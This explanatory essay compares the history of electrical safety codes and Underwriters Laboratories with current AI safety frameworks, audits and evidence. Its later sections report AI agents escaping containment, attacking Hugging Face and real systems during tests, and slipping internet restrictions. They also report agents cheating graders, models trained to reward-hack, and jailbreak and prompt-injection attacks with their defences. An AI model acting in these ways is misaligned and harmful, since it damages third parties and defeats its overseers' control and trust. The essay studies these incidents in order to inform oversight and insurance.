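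Existing rules also required conduits, the tubes through which electricians pull wires, to provide insulation in addition to the covering on the wire. Alfred Stone, an architect, complained that this tied builders to two or three patented products and made concealed wiring too expensive for many customers. Brophy had tested samples of the tubing and found they insulated far worse than any wire then in use. Other delegates described buildings whose wires had lasted a decade or more in plain metal pipes.

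William Merrill, who represented the National Board of Fire Underwriters, argued for lining the iron pipe that held the wires, though only for the sake of argument. He said that years without trouble didn't prove construction was good, and gave the example of two high-voltage wires in New Jersey that had been fastened to a door frame with metal staples for eight years without trouble. A lining might also protect the wire from rough edges inside the pipe. Francis Crocker of the electrical engineers' institute expected unlined pipe to succeed but thought only long experience could settle the question.

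The 1897 code described conduits as "merely raceways" that nobody should rely on for insulation. It also prohibited staples for ordinary low-voltage wiring.

Some dangers arose even when wires were thick enough and well insulated. Brophy had seen two iron pipes lying side by side become red hot when each held one wire of the same alternating-current circuit. The magnetic field around a single wire carrying alternating current keeps reversing direction, which heats the iron. A correct fuse on each wire might not have prevented this, because the currents could have been normal. When both wires run through the same pipe, their currents are opposite, so their magnetic fields largely cancel. The 1897 code required installers to put both wires in the same conduit.

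The committee allowed more than one method on some unsettled questions. It required a generator's frame to be insulated from the ground, but if that was impracticable, the local inspection department could give written permission to leave the insulation out. The installer then had to do the opposite and connect the frame firmly to the ground. At the conference, Charles Scott of Westinghouse had argued that there were good reasons for both methods and that the rules should not prescribe one for every case.

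New editions of the code appeared about every two years. NEMA's *The 1920 National Electrical Code* (2019) counts the 1920 edition as the 13th and the 2020 edition, at nearly 900 pages, as the 55th. Some changes followed new inventions. In 1920, for example, the rule on "wireless telegraph apparatus" became a rule on "radio signaling apparatus". Electricians could get the current rules cheaply. Lantern's *Optic Projection*, an early handbook, told readers that the insurers would send the rules and a list of approved fittings for five cents in stamps to cover postage.

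Committees could revise the electrical code this often without starting again because current heats a wire in the same way whatever it powers. They could change a limit or add a device and keep the reasoning behind the rule. To last in the same way, a code for AI will need to deal with failures whose causes stay much the same from one model to the next.

The insurers' association of inspectors sponsored the code until 1911, when the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) took over. Fire insurers had also founded the NFPA, in 1896. CSIS notes that state and local governments almost always adopt such codes, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces them.

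### A label in place of an expert

An inspector could check a wire against a table, but he could not tell by looking at a new switch whether it would overheat. The code often just required an "approved" fitting. Somebody had to decide which fittings to approve, and Merrill had been trying to organise this since before the conference.

According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, Merrill studied electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and became an inspector for Boston's fire insurers. He urged them to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they turned him down.

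In 1892 insurers considered refusing to cover the Chicago world's fair, where miles of wiring ran beneath buildings faced with jute and plaster. Chicago's insurers brought Merrill in to inspect the wiring, and they decided to cover the fair at least partly because of his work. Afterwards he opened a testing bureau with backing from fire insurers and some equipment manufacturers. The bureau became Underwriters' Laboratories, now known as UL. Brady's *129 Years* says that it started with $350 of equipment and that Merrill signed its first test report on March 24, 1894. The report was about a non-combustible insulating material, according to Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between UL Then and Now*.

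At the 1896 conference Merrill asked for rules that would put "as few duties on the inspectors as possible". The 1899 edition of the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* came with a supplement that listed approved fittings, so electricians knew in advance what insurers would accept. Underwriters could check whether a switch was on the list instead of having to judge it themselves.

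But a list can't show that the switch in the wall is as good as the one the laboratory tested. A manufacturer might send in a carefully made sample and then use cheaper materials in the factory. The laboratory began putting labels on products in about 1905 to deal with this problem. Schulte (2012), in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*, reproduces a speech in which Merrill explained how the system worked by 1914:

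1. Engineers tested a sample in Chicago or New York.
2. A council of 22 experts reviewed the results and decided whether the product met the standard.
3. Inspectors visited the factory, daily if necessary, and tested its output.
4. Products that matched the approved sample got a label.
5. In some industries, the laboratory collected products after months or years of use and tested them again.

Inspectors were visiting about 1,000 factories, and manufacturers had used about 40 million labels in the previous year. Sixty per cent of the laboratory's work took place away from its own plant. Merrill called it a fallacy to believe that testing one sample was enough, and thought that belief as outdated as having no tests at all.

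The label still covered only the product. An electrician could install a good switch badly, and Brophy said that some contractors in Boston hid their work from the insurers and the city. Insurers also needed inspectors to visit buildings, preferably before anyone closed up the walls.

### Who paid for the tests?

Insurers and some manufacturers paid to set up the laboratory, but client fees later supported it, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. This created a conflict of interest, because the laboratory might lose customers if it failed too many products. It could also earn more if insurers and governments required approval for more kinds of equipment.

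Merrill could influence those requirements. He ran the laboratory while he sat on the committee that drafted the 1897 code, and he became president of the NFPA the year it took over the code.

The system had some safeguards. Fire insurers had a strong reason to want honest tests, because they would pay for the fires that bad products caused. The council that approved products included the director of the federal Bureau of Standards. The 1896 conference decided that manufacturers could attend and speak at future meetings but could not vote on rules. One manufacturer's representative strongly supported this restriction. Power companies kept a vote through their association, although they too would have to pay for stricter rules.

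It is hard to judge from *Engineering Progress* how well these safeguards worked, because the laboratory authorised the book. The safeguards at least gave people with different interests a chance to object, as Stone did over the patented conduits.

### Did the rules prevent fires?

There is little direct evidence that the rules reduced fires. There seems to be no count from after they took effect to compare with the 23 fires of 1881. Such a count would have the same weakness as the boiler figures, because many more buildings had electricity by then and equipment was improving. In 1896, for example, one delegate recalled that early wires insulated with paraffin had caused a great deal of trouble until installers switched to a better kind.

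The Chicago fair also provides little evidence of how much Merrill reduced electrical fires. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* claims that the fair had no major electrical fire, while *Engineering Progress* says that electrical fires persisted but that the organisers kept them to a minimum. Nobody can say how many there would have been without Merrill, and the fair had also strengthened its fire department and water supply. The worst fire while the fair was open killed twelve firemen, and it was so deadly because of a badly designed smokestack.

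Insurers did keep some statistics. Merrill said in 1896 that stray currents reaching iron pipes and other grounded metalwork caused more burn-outs than anything else. Insurers could use figures like these to see which failures needed attention, but not to judge whether a rule worked.

As with boilers, the case for the rules rests mostly on physics and measurements like Kennelly's. An insurer could be sure that, during an overload, a 17-ampere fuse would keep a No. 12 wire cooler than a 40-ampere fuse would, and that a cooler wire was less likely to damage its insulation or start a fire. But the insurer could not have said how many fires the smaller fuse would prevent, or how large a discount the owner deserved for fitting it.

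## Which safety practices for advanced AI have been written down?

Standards bodies, governments and AI companies have written a great deal about AI safety since 2023, mostly process rules for assessing risks, recording decisions and reporting accidents. Very little of it resembles the electrical code's table of wire sizes and currents, which an inspector can apply without relying on the owner's judgment. The closest equivalents are in guidelines that one developer wrote for its own training runs and expects to keep changing.

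### Standards that any organisation can follow

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI. NIST divides risk management into four functions, govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation makes somebody responsible for risks, works out what could go wrong in a particular use, measures those risks and deals with the worst.

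Under the "map" function, the organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate and records the decision. NIST does not set a limit because the right one depends on the use, which is reasonable for a document that has to suit both a hospital and a games company. But when an applicant says it follows the framework, an underwriter learns only that it has chosen a limit, not whether that limit is sensible.

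Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023. They check, for example, that the organisation has an AI policy, assesses how its systems could affect people and corrects the faults it finds. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not the AI itself, so two companies could hold the same certificate even if one sells a much less reliable chatbot than the other.

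The European Union (EU) is drafting standards with more legal force. Under its AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. These standards mostly concern "high-risk" products, such as software that sorts job applications, rather than the general-purpose models behind them. The committees drafting them missed their original deadline in 2025. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first draft to reach public consultation was about quality management, so it too consists largely of process rules. AIUC-1, a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also covers products, specifically AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

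### Rules for the most capable models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models and deals with four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and humans losing control of the AI.

For each risk, the developer has to define measurable tiers of danger, test which tier the model has reached, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and then report to the EU's AI Office. Because the tiers are measurable, an outsider can check the model against them, but the developer chooses where each tier begins. The code is more exact about reporting accidents, where a regulator can set deadlines without knowing what makes a model safe. A developer has two days to make its first report of an incident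 that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and ten days for one in which somebody dies.

Developers had begun writing their own rules earlier. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and a company piloted the first one that September. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models.) In these policies, the developer usually names a dangerous capability in advance and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them.

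OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets "critical capability levels", with tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching one.

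These capability thresholds depend on tests, as performance rules do, but they set only the point at which a model needs more protection. The developer still has to judge how much protection is enough. A performance rule for a medicine bottle, by contrast, sets the test result that makes the bottle acceptable.

Even the threshold can be hard to apply, and it leaves much more room for dispute than a boiler inspector's gauge reading. Under one of OpenAI's descriptions, a model has Critical cyber capability if it can attack many well-defended critical systems, without human help, through previously unknown flaws. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Tyler Johnson, who founded a watchdog group called the Midas Project, said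 that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold. They had worked alone for a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Somebody could reply that one company is not "many" critical systems. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold, and said it was reviewing the incident.

A developer can also change its rules. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rulebook in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic had already rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. The older policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on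 published plans and regular risk reports. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but an insurer that had given a discount for the old commitment would have seen it withdrawn partway through the insurance term.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the developer assesses the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the developer decides what to promise in it. SB 53 does not require an audit. When a developer releases a new model, it must disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but it does not have to involve any.

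Developers also have to explain how they have taken account of national and international standards. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. The framework lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform OpenAI's approach. Under ISO 42001, each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so an auditor who followed these references from the law to the standard would end up relying on OpenAI's own judgement.

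New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The act puts its oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers. That could eventually help insurers, who badly need incident data, but the act does not specify which safeguards an auditor should expect a good developer to have.

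Two California bills deal with auditors more directly. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence. It would determine who may carry out an audit, but not what the auditor should look for. SB 813, as introduced the same year, would let the state license private organisations to certify models. Those organisations would propose their own ways of judging whether a developer had reduced the risks enough, so the bill would leave them to define good practice.

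Developers have asked for federal rules as well. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill in October. According to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026), the bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models routinely. It would also let the government block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control.

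These numbers are precise, but they measure the size of a disaster, not a property of the model. Somebody would still need a test to show that a particular model was about to cause one. The Trump administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight, according to Ghaffary.

Australia announced in November 2026 that it would impose safety duties on frontier developers and create a regulator to enforce them. The duties would include security controls, independent evaluations and rapid incident reports. A summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), notes that the announcement left open which companies and models the duties would cover.

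The table gives one requirement from each of the main documents.

| Document | One of its requirements, paraphrased | Kind of rule | Who decides what is safe enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Decide how much risk to tolerate and record it | Process | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess how an AI system could affect people | Process | The organisation |
| Draft European standard | Run a quality management system | Process | The company, within the AI Act |
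| EU code of practice | Define measurable tiers for each risk | Process, with capability tests | The developer, with the AI Office reviewing its reports |
| Anthropic's policy | Publish regular reports on risk | Process | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Have safeguards ready before releasing a "High" model | Process, with capability tests | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Test for early signs of a critical capability | Process, with capability tests | Google DeepMind |
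| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Process | The developer |
| RAISE Act | Report a safety incident within 72 hours | Process | The developer |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Let independent evaluators review models | Process | The developer, unless the government blocks a release |

An insurer could make any of these a policy condition and could usually check whether the customer had complied. Estimating how compliance changed the expected loss would be much harder.

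### Safety cases

Some other dangerous industries use safety cases for designs too complicated for a simple table of rules. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The company has to make that argument and support each step with evidence, rather than check off rules.

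A developer that wants to show that a model in training can't attack anyone else's computers might argue that the model has no route to the internet, that a monitor would notice an attempt to find one, and that staff would stop the run in time. Each claim needs its own evidence. The developer could test the first by asking a skilled team to look for a way out, and the second by staging attempts and counting how many the monitor catches. A reviewer can then see which claim has the weakest support.

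The argument fails if the developer has overlooked a route. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and sent questions to a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. A safety case written the week before could have cited many successful tests of the restrictions and still been wrong.

Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed the dangers that destroyed it.

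On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards the better attempts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

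OpenAI's guidelines require someone from another team to look for holes in the argument of a case and write a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the argument. These are process rules, although the dissenting report at least guards against the complacency that Haddon-Cave found.

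Other parts of the guidelines are much closer to design rules. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several:

- Developers should keep records of what agents do in storage that nobody can alter afterwards.
- The automatic graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model could learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader and hides its real plan.
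- A serious alert should reach a person on call, and the system should be able to pause the run automatically.

An inspector with access could check the storage settings and the grader's inputs. The inspector could test the pause much as a boiler's safety valve is tested, by triggering an alert, telling staff to ignore it and timing how long the run continues.

OpenAI has since added a stricter rule. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, says the company has introduced safety cases and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment.

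In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the September guidelines would be enough, but thought fully following them would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens once employees or customers start using the model, so an insurer of a clinic's booking assistant would learn little from them.

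### When should a rule be specific?

The lack of detail in most of these documents is partly deliberate. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argued that governments should begin with broad principles for frontier AI and make them more specific over time.

A safety requirement can be a principle, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", or a rule, such as one requiring developers to fine-tune their models by a named method. Developers and regulators can easily tell whether the rule has been followed. But a better method may come along, or a developer may use the required method badly and still comply. The old requirement for insulated conduits had a similar fault. The principle would not go out of date, but a developer could not be sure it had complied, and a regulator would have to work harder to prove a violation.

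Schuett and colleagues treat the choice as a scale, on which different requirements can sit at different points. They argue for starting near the broad end because they assume that people understand the risks poorly, that the risks are changing quickly, and that many safety practices are still new. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent better practices, but have interests that differ from the public's. Finally, they assume that regulators, who lack expertise and information, will find it easier to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires. They accept that someone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more specific rules from the start.

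Governments have mostly followed the first half of this advice. SB 53 and the EU code set broad duties and leave developers to fill in the safeguards. Their specific requirements mostly cover publishing documents and reporting incidents. OpenAI's guidelines also fit the assumption that developers will invent new practices, though it took a serious incident to prompt the guidelines.

The second half of the advice was that regulators and third parties should closely monitor how developers apply the principles, and that governments should urgently build the expertise to do so. This has gone less well. The EU code usually calls for independent evaluators, but California lets developers do without them, and Australia has only just announced its regulator. Broad principles without close oversight come close to letting each company judge its own compliance. OpenAI's *People must remain in control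 of the future*, from late November 2026, complains that the company makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It says that OpenAI's September pause came at "a real competitive cost", which supports the assumption that a developer's commercial interests can conflict with caution.

Schuett and colleagues were writing for regulators, but insurers need specific rules earlier than regulators do. A regulator can tell a company that its safeguards are inadequate and give it six months to improve them. An insurer that makes "reasonable safeguards" a policy condition may find out what the phrase means only after an accident, when it and the customer are disputing a claim. The reasons for not writing specific rules yet still apply to both.

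### What can an auditor check?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what independent audits of developers could look like. Its 48 authors include Trout and a colleague from his insurance start-up, as well as an employee of UL Solutions, which grew out of Merrill's laboratory. Not all of them endorse every claim.

In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, an auditor would verify what the company says about its safety and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The auditor could look inside the model, see how the company trained it, read internal records and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company because a model can cause harm before its release, and thieves could steal a model that had passed every test of its behaviour.

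Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and examines the company more broadly. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not feasible yet.

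An insurer that relies on an audit today must therefore accept some risk that the company has misled the auditor. The insurer's right to cancel the policy over a material lie helps little if nobody can discover the lie.

Audits of AI also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, since developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would prompt another review, and software would monitor the rest continuously. Merrill's factory inspections had a similar purpose, but his inspectors checked that a product had stayed the same, while an AI auditor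 has to expect it to change.

Even with better access, auditors would still need a standard to compare the company with. The three available are the company's own policies, the law, which mostly refers back to those policies, and industry best practice, on which the industry has not yet agreed. An auditor can therefore confirm that a developer kept its promises without having a firm basis for saying that they were good enough.

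### Who would keep the rules up to date?

A code also needs a recognised body to revise it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are trying to set one up, modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They hope to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

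SAFA's planned jobs include supporting outside tests of models before release, setting rules for reporting incidents and accrediting auditors. Its founders have not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, according to another Wallstreetcn report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Some people in the industry worry that it could become a barrier to competitors, especially those that release their models for anyone to download. SAFA's founders make AI models themselves, whereas the electrical conference of 1896, which had a similar concern, let manufacturers speak but not vote.

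In November, ten AI companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits them to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

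OpenAI has suggested a number that such standards could use. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N pieces of text that actually come next, then

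perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a text has four pieces, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely options for each piece. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity also depends on the text, so developers would have to agree on a common test and keep it out of their training data.

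Under the proposal, developers would stop at an agreed perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI wants the first requirement to cover "monitorability", which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. That could become a performance rule if, for example, developers had to show that their monitors caught 99 of 100 staged attempts to cheat. OpenAI's November statement gives no figure for perplexity or monitorability.

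With a limit on perplexity, a developer would know where to stop, much as a boiler's owner did with a pressure limit. But OpenAI offers no equivalent of the boiler plate formula for linking a model's perplexity to the chance of an accident.

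## What evidence shows that AI safety measures prevent harm?

Several AI safety measures have reduced bad behaviour in tests, sometimes by a large margin. None of the studies below shows that a measure led to fewer accidents or insurance claims. The boiler and electrical codes also had little evidence of that kind, but they were based on physics, whereas AI developers can rarely predict from theory what a change will do to a language model.

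Ordinary computer security, such as cutting a test system off from the internet, has more predictable effects. In the best-documented AI accidents of 2026, weak security let misbehaving models escape containment.

### Screening requests and answers

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", ways of wording a request so that the model answers anyway. A classifier is a second program that reads the conversation and blocks it if it looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

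Anthropic began with a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution. A language model then generated example conversations on both kinds of topic, including translations and known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained two classifiers on these conversations, one to check requests and one to check answers. The second scores an answer while the model is still writing it, so it can stop the answer partway through.

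Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard and offered prizes of up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that would work on ten forbidden questions. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

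A later version blocked more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of real customers' requests, about one in 260, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on a different version, so an underwriter who skimmed the study might wrongly assume that the version with the low refusal rate had also faced them.

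Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers later found 13 attacks on the older design that each worked on more than five of eight forbidden questions, including four that worked on all eight. The older classifiers judged requests and answers separately, so Anthropic replaced them with one that reads both together.

That made the system more expensive, and Anthropic cut the cost by checking conversations in two stages. A simple probe reads the model's internal activity at almost no cost and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a full classifier. For those conversations, the system combines the two results:

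final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The finished system uses 3.5 per cent of the computing power the older classifiers needed. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 per cent of requests, some of which were presumably dangerous. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break it and found one attack that worked on more than five questions. That is about 5 per million, compared with 19 per million for the older design. However, one success is too few to show how much better the new system is.

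People competing for prizes may also differ from real attackers. Specialists working outside the prize scheme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

It is much harder to say whether classifiers have prevented an attack. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed answers to a long series of questions to carry out a complex scientific process, so a safeguard that blocks universal jailbreaks should remove most of the help. This causal reasoning is sensible, but nobody knows how many people would try or how many would succeed with the answers. Such attacks are also so rare that an insurer could wait decades for enough claims to find out.

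A classifier also has to be switched on to prevent harm. Anthropic did not run its weapons classifiers on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic could still have truthfully answered yes to an insurer that asked only whether its models had such classifiers.

Most organizations that deploy AI face losses of a more ordinary kind. A clinic's booking assistant is much more likely to leak a patient's details than to help someone build a weapon, and these studies did not test for leaks.

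### Limiting what a planted instruction can do

An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may obey text that somebody wrote to look like an instruction. This attack is called "prompt injection". Researchers have already found planted instructions on public web pages, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026).

Developers can train the model to ignore such text, or they can design the software around the model so that obeying it does less damage. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes the second approach. It splits the work into three parts:

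1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan, in the form of a short computer program.
2. Another model reads the untrusted text and extracts information from it, but cannot take any actions.
3. Ordinary software runs the plan, records where each piece of information came from and checks every action against a set of rules.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a contract to a client at the address given in an email. An attacker who controls the email can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the email. The attacker could still put a false address in it, but the software tracks that the address came from an untrusted source, and a rule could stop the agent from sending confidential files there.

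*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with limiting only which services an agent may use. Under that kind of limit, an agent allowed to send email can still email the wrong person.

The guarantee holds only if somebody writes the right rules and the software that enforces them works. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing the restricted form of Python that CaMeL uses for its plans, because some of the language's features make it hard to give strong guarantees about how information flows. CaMeL also can't ensure that the reading model gives a truthful summary of a misleading document.

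CaMeL's design also rules out some useful tasks. If a user says "do whatever my landlord's email asks", the planning model would have to read the email to write the plan, and CaMeL forbids that. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL is much more secure than several simpler defences and loses comparatively little usefulness. The simpler defences include marking untrusted text and repeating the user's request after it. Companies now also use several agents together, which creates a new problem because one agent can store a planted instruction in a database where another will read it.

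CaMeL's rules limit an agent's actions whichever model it uses, much as a fuse limits the current whatever the owner plugs in. If the developer updates the model halfway through an insurance policy, the agent may become better or worse at its tasks, but the rules should still hold. An insurer could ask to see the rules and test whether they block some forbidden actions.

### Training models to behave better

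Most of a model's good behaviour comes from its training. Researchers usually study this by training a model against a particular fault and comparing its test scores before and after. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did this for ten faults, including deception, flattery and obeying planted instructions.

They gave most of the work to AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small, openly available model. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive its scores on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Chen and colleagues measured progress as the share of the gap to a perfect score that the training had closed:

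share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 40 to 85 out of 100 has gained 45 of the 60 points it was missing, or 75 per cent of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share across the benchmarks. That mean is zero if the score on any benchmark does not improve, so an agent could not do well by improving on only one.

According to a summary by Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. These figures are somewhat inflated, because agents tried about 150 methods for each fault and the highest score is usually partly due to luck. The better evidence is that, for all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. An insurer that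 gave a premium credit for a high score on one published benchmark might therefore be rewarding an improvement that extends little beyond that benchmark.

Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to commercial practice, in which an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65 per cent of the gap in simulated conversations, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training.

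Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive heavy training on other tasks, and a model could easily go through such training before it reaches customers. They looked for side effects only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in case it scored higher by chance. A monitor caught these cases, but Chen and colleagues warn that future agents might try harder to avoid detection.

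Anthropic has also run an experiment in the opposite direction, which gives better evidence about causes. Models in training sometimes earn a reward by cheating on a task instead of doing it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed this. The model became willing to break out of a simulated test environment and attack simulated companies to get a better score. The same model did not behave nearly as badly before this training.

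Anthropic reports that in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while eight of the company's ordinary models never did. This supports a rule requiring developers to check training tasks for ways to cheat. An auditor could inspect a sample of the tasks.

The experiment does not show how strict the rule should be. In an April 2026 review, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of its real training tasks for problems including cheating and broken instructions. Nobody knows how much safer a model would be if that figure fell to 1 per cent. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings, so a record of human review for every task would not prove that the tasks were sound.

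### Testing a model before release

An evaluation makes a model safer only if the developer acts on the result and the result holds in real use. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that four of its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems while taking security tests. Anthropic writes that its checks before release "did not warn us" that the models could behave so badly. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave conflicting signs about whether the setting was real and could not be solved by permitted means.

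Anthropic then built simulations of such situations. The table shows how often each model misbehaved in two of them.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
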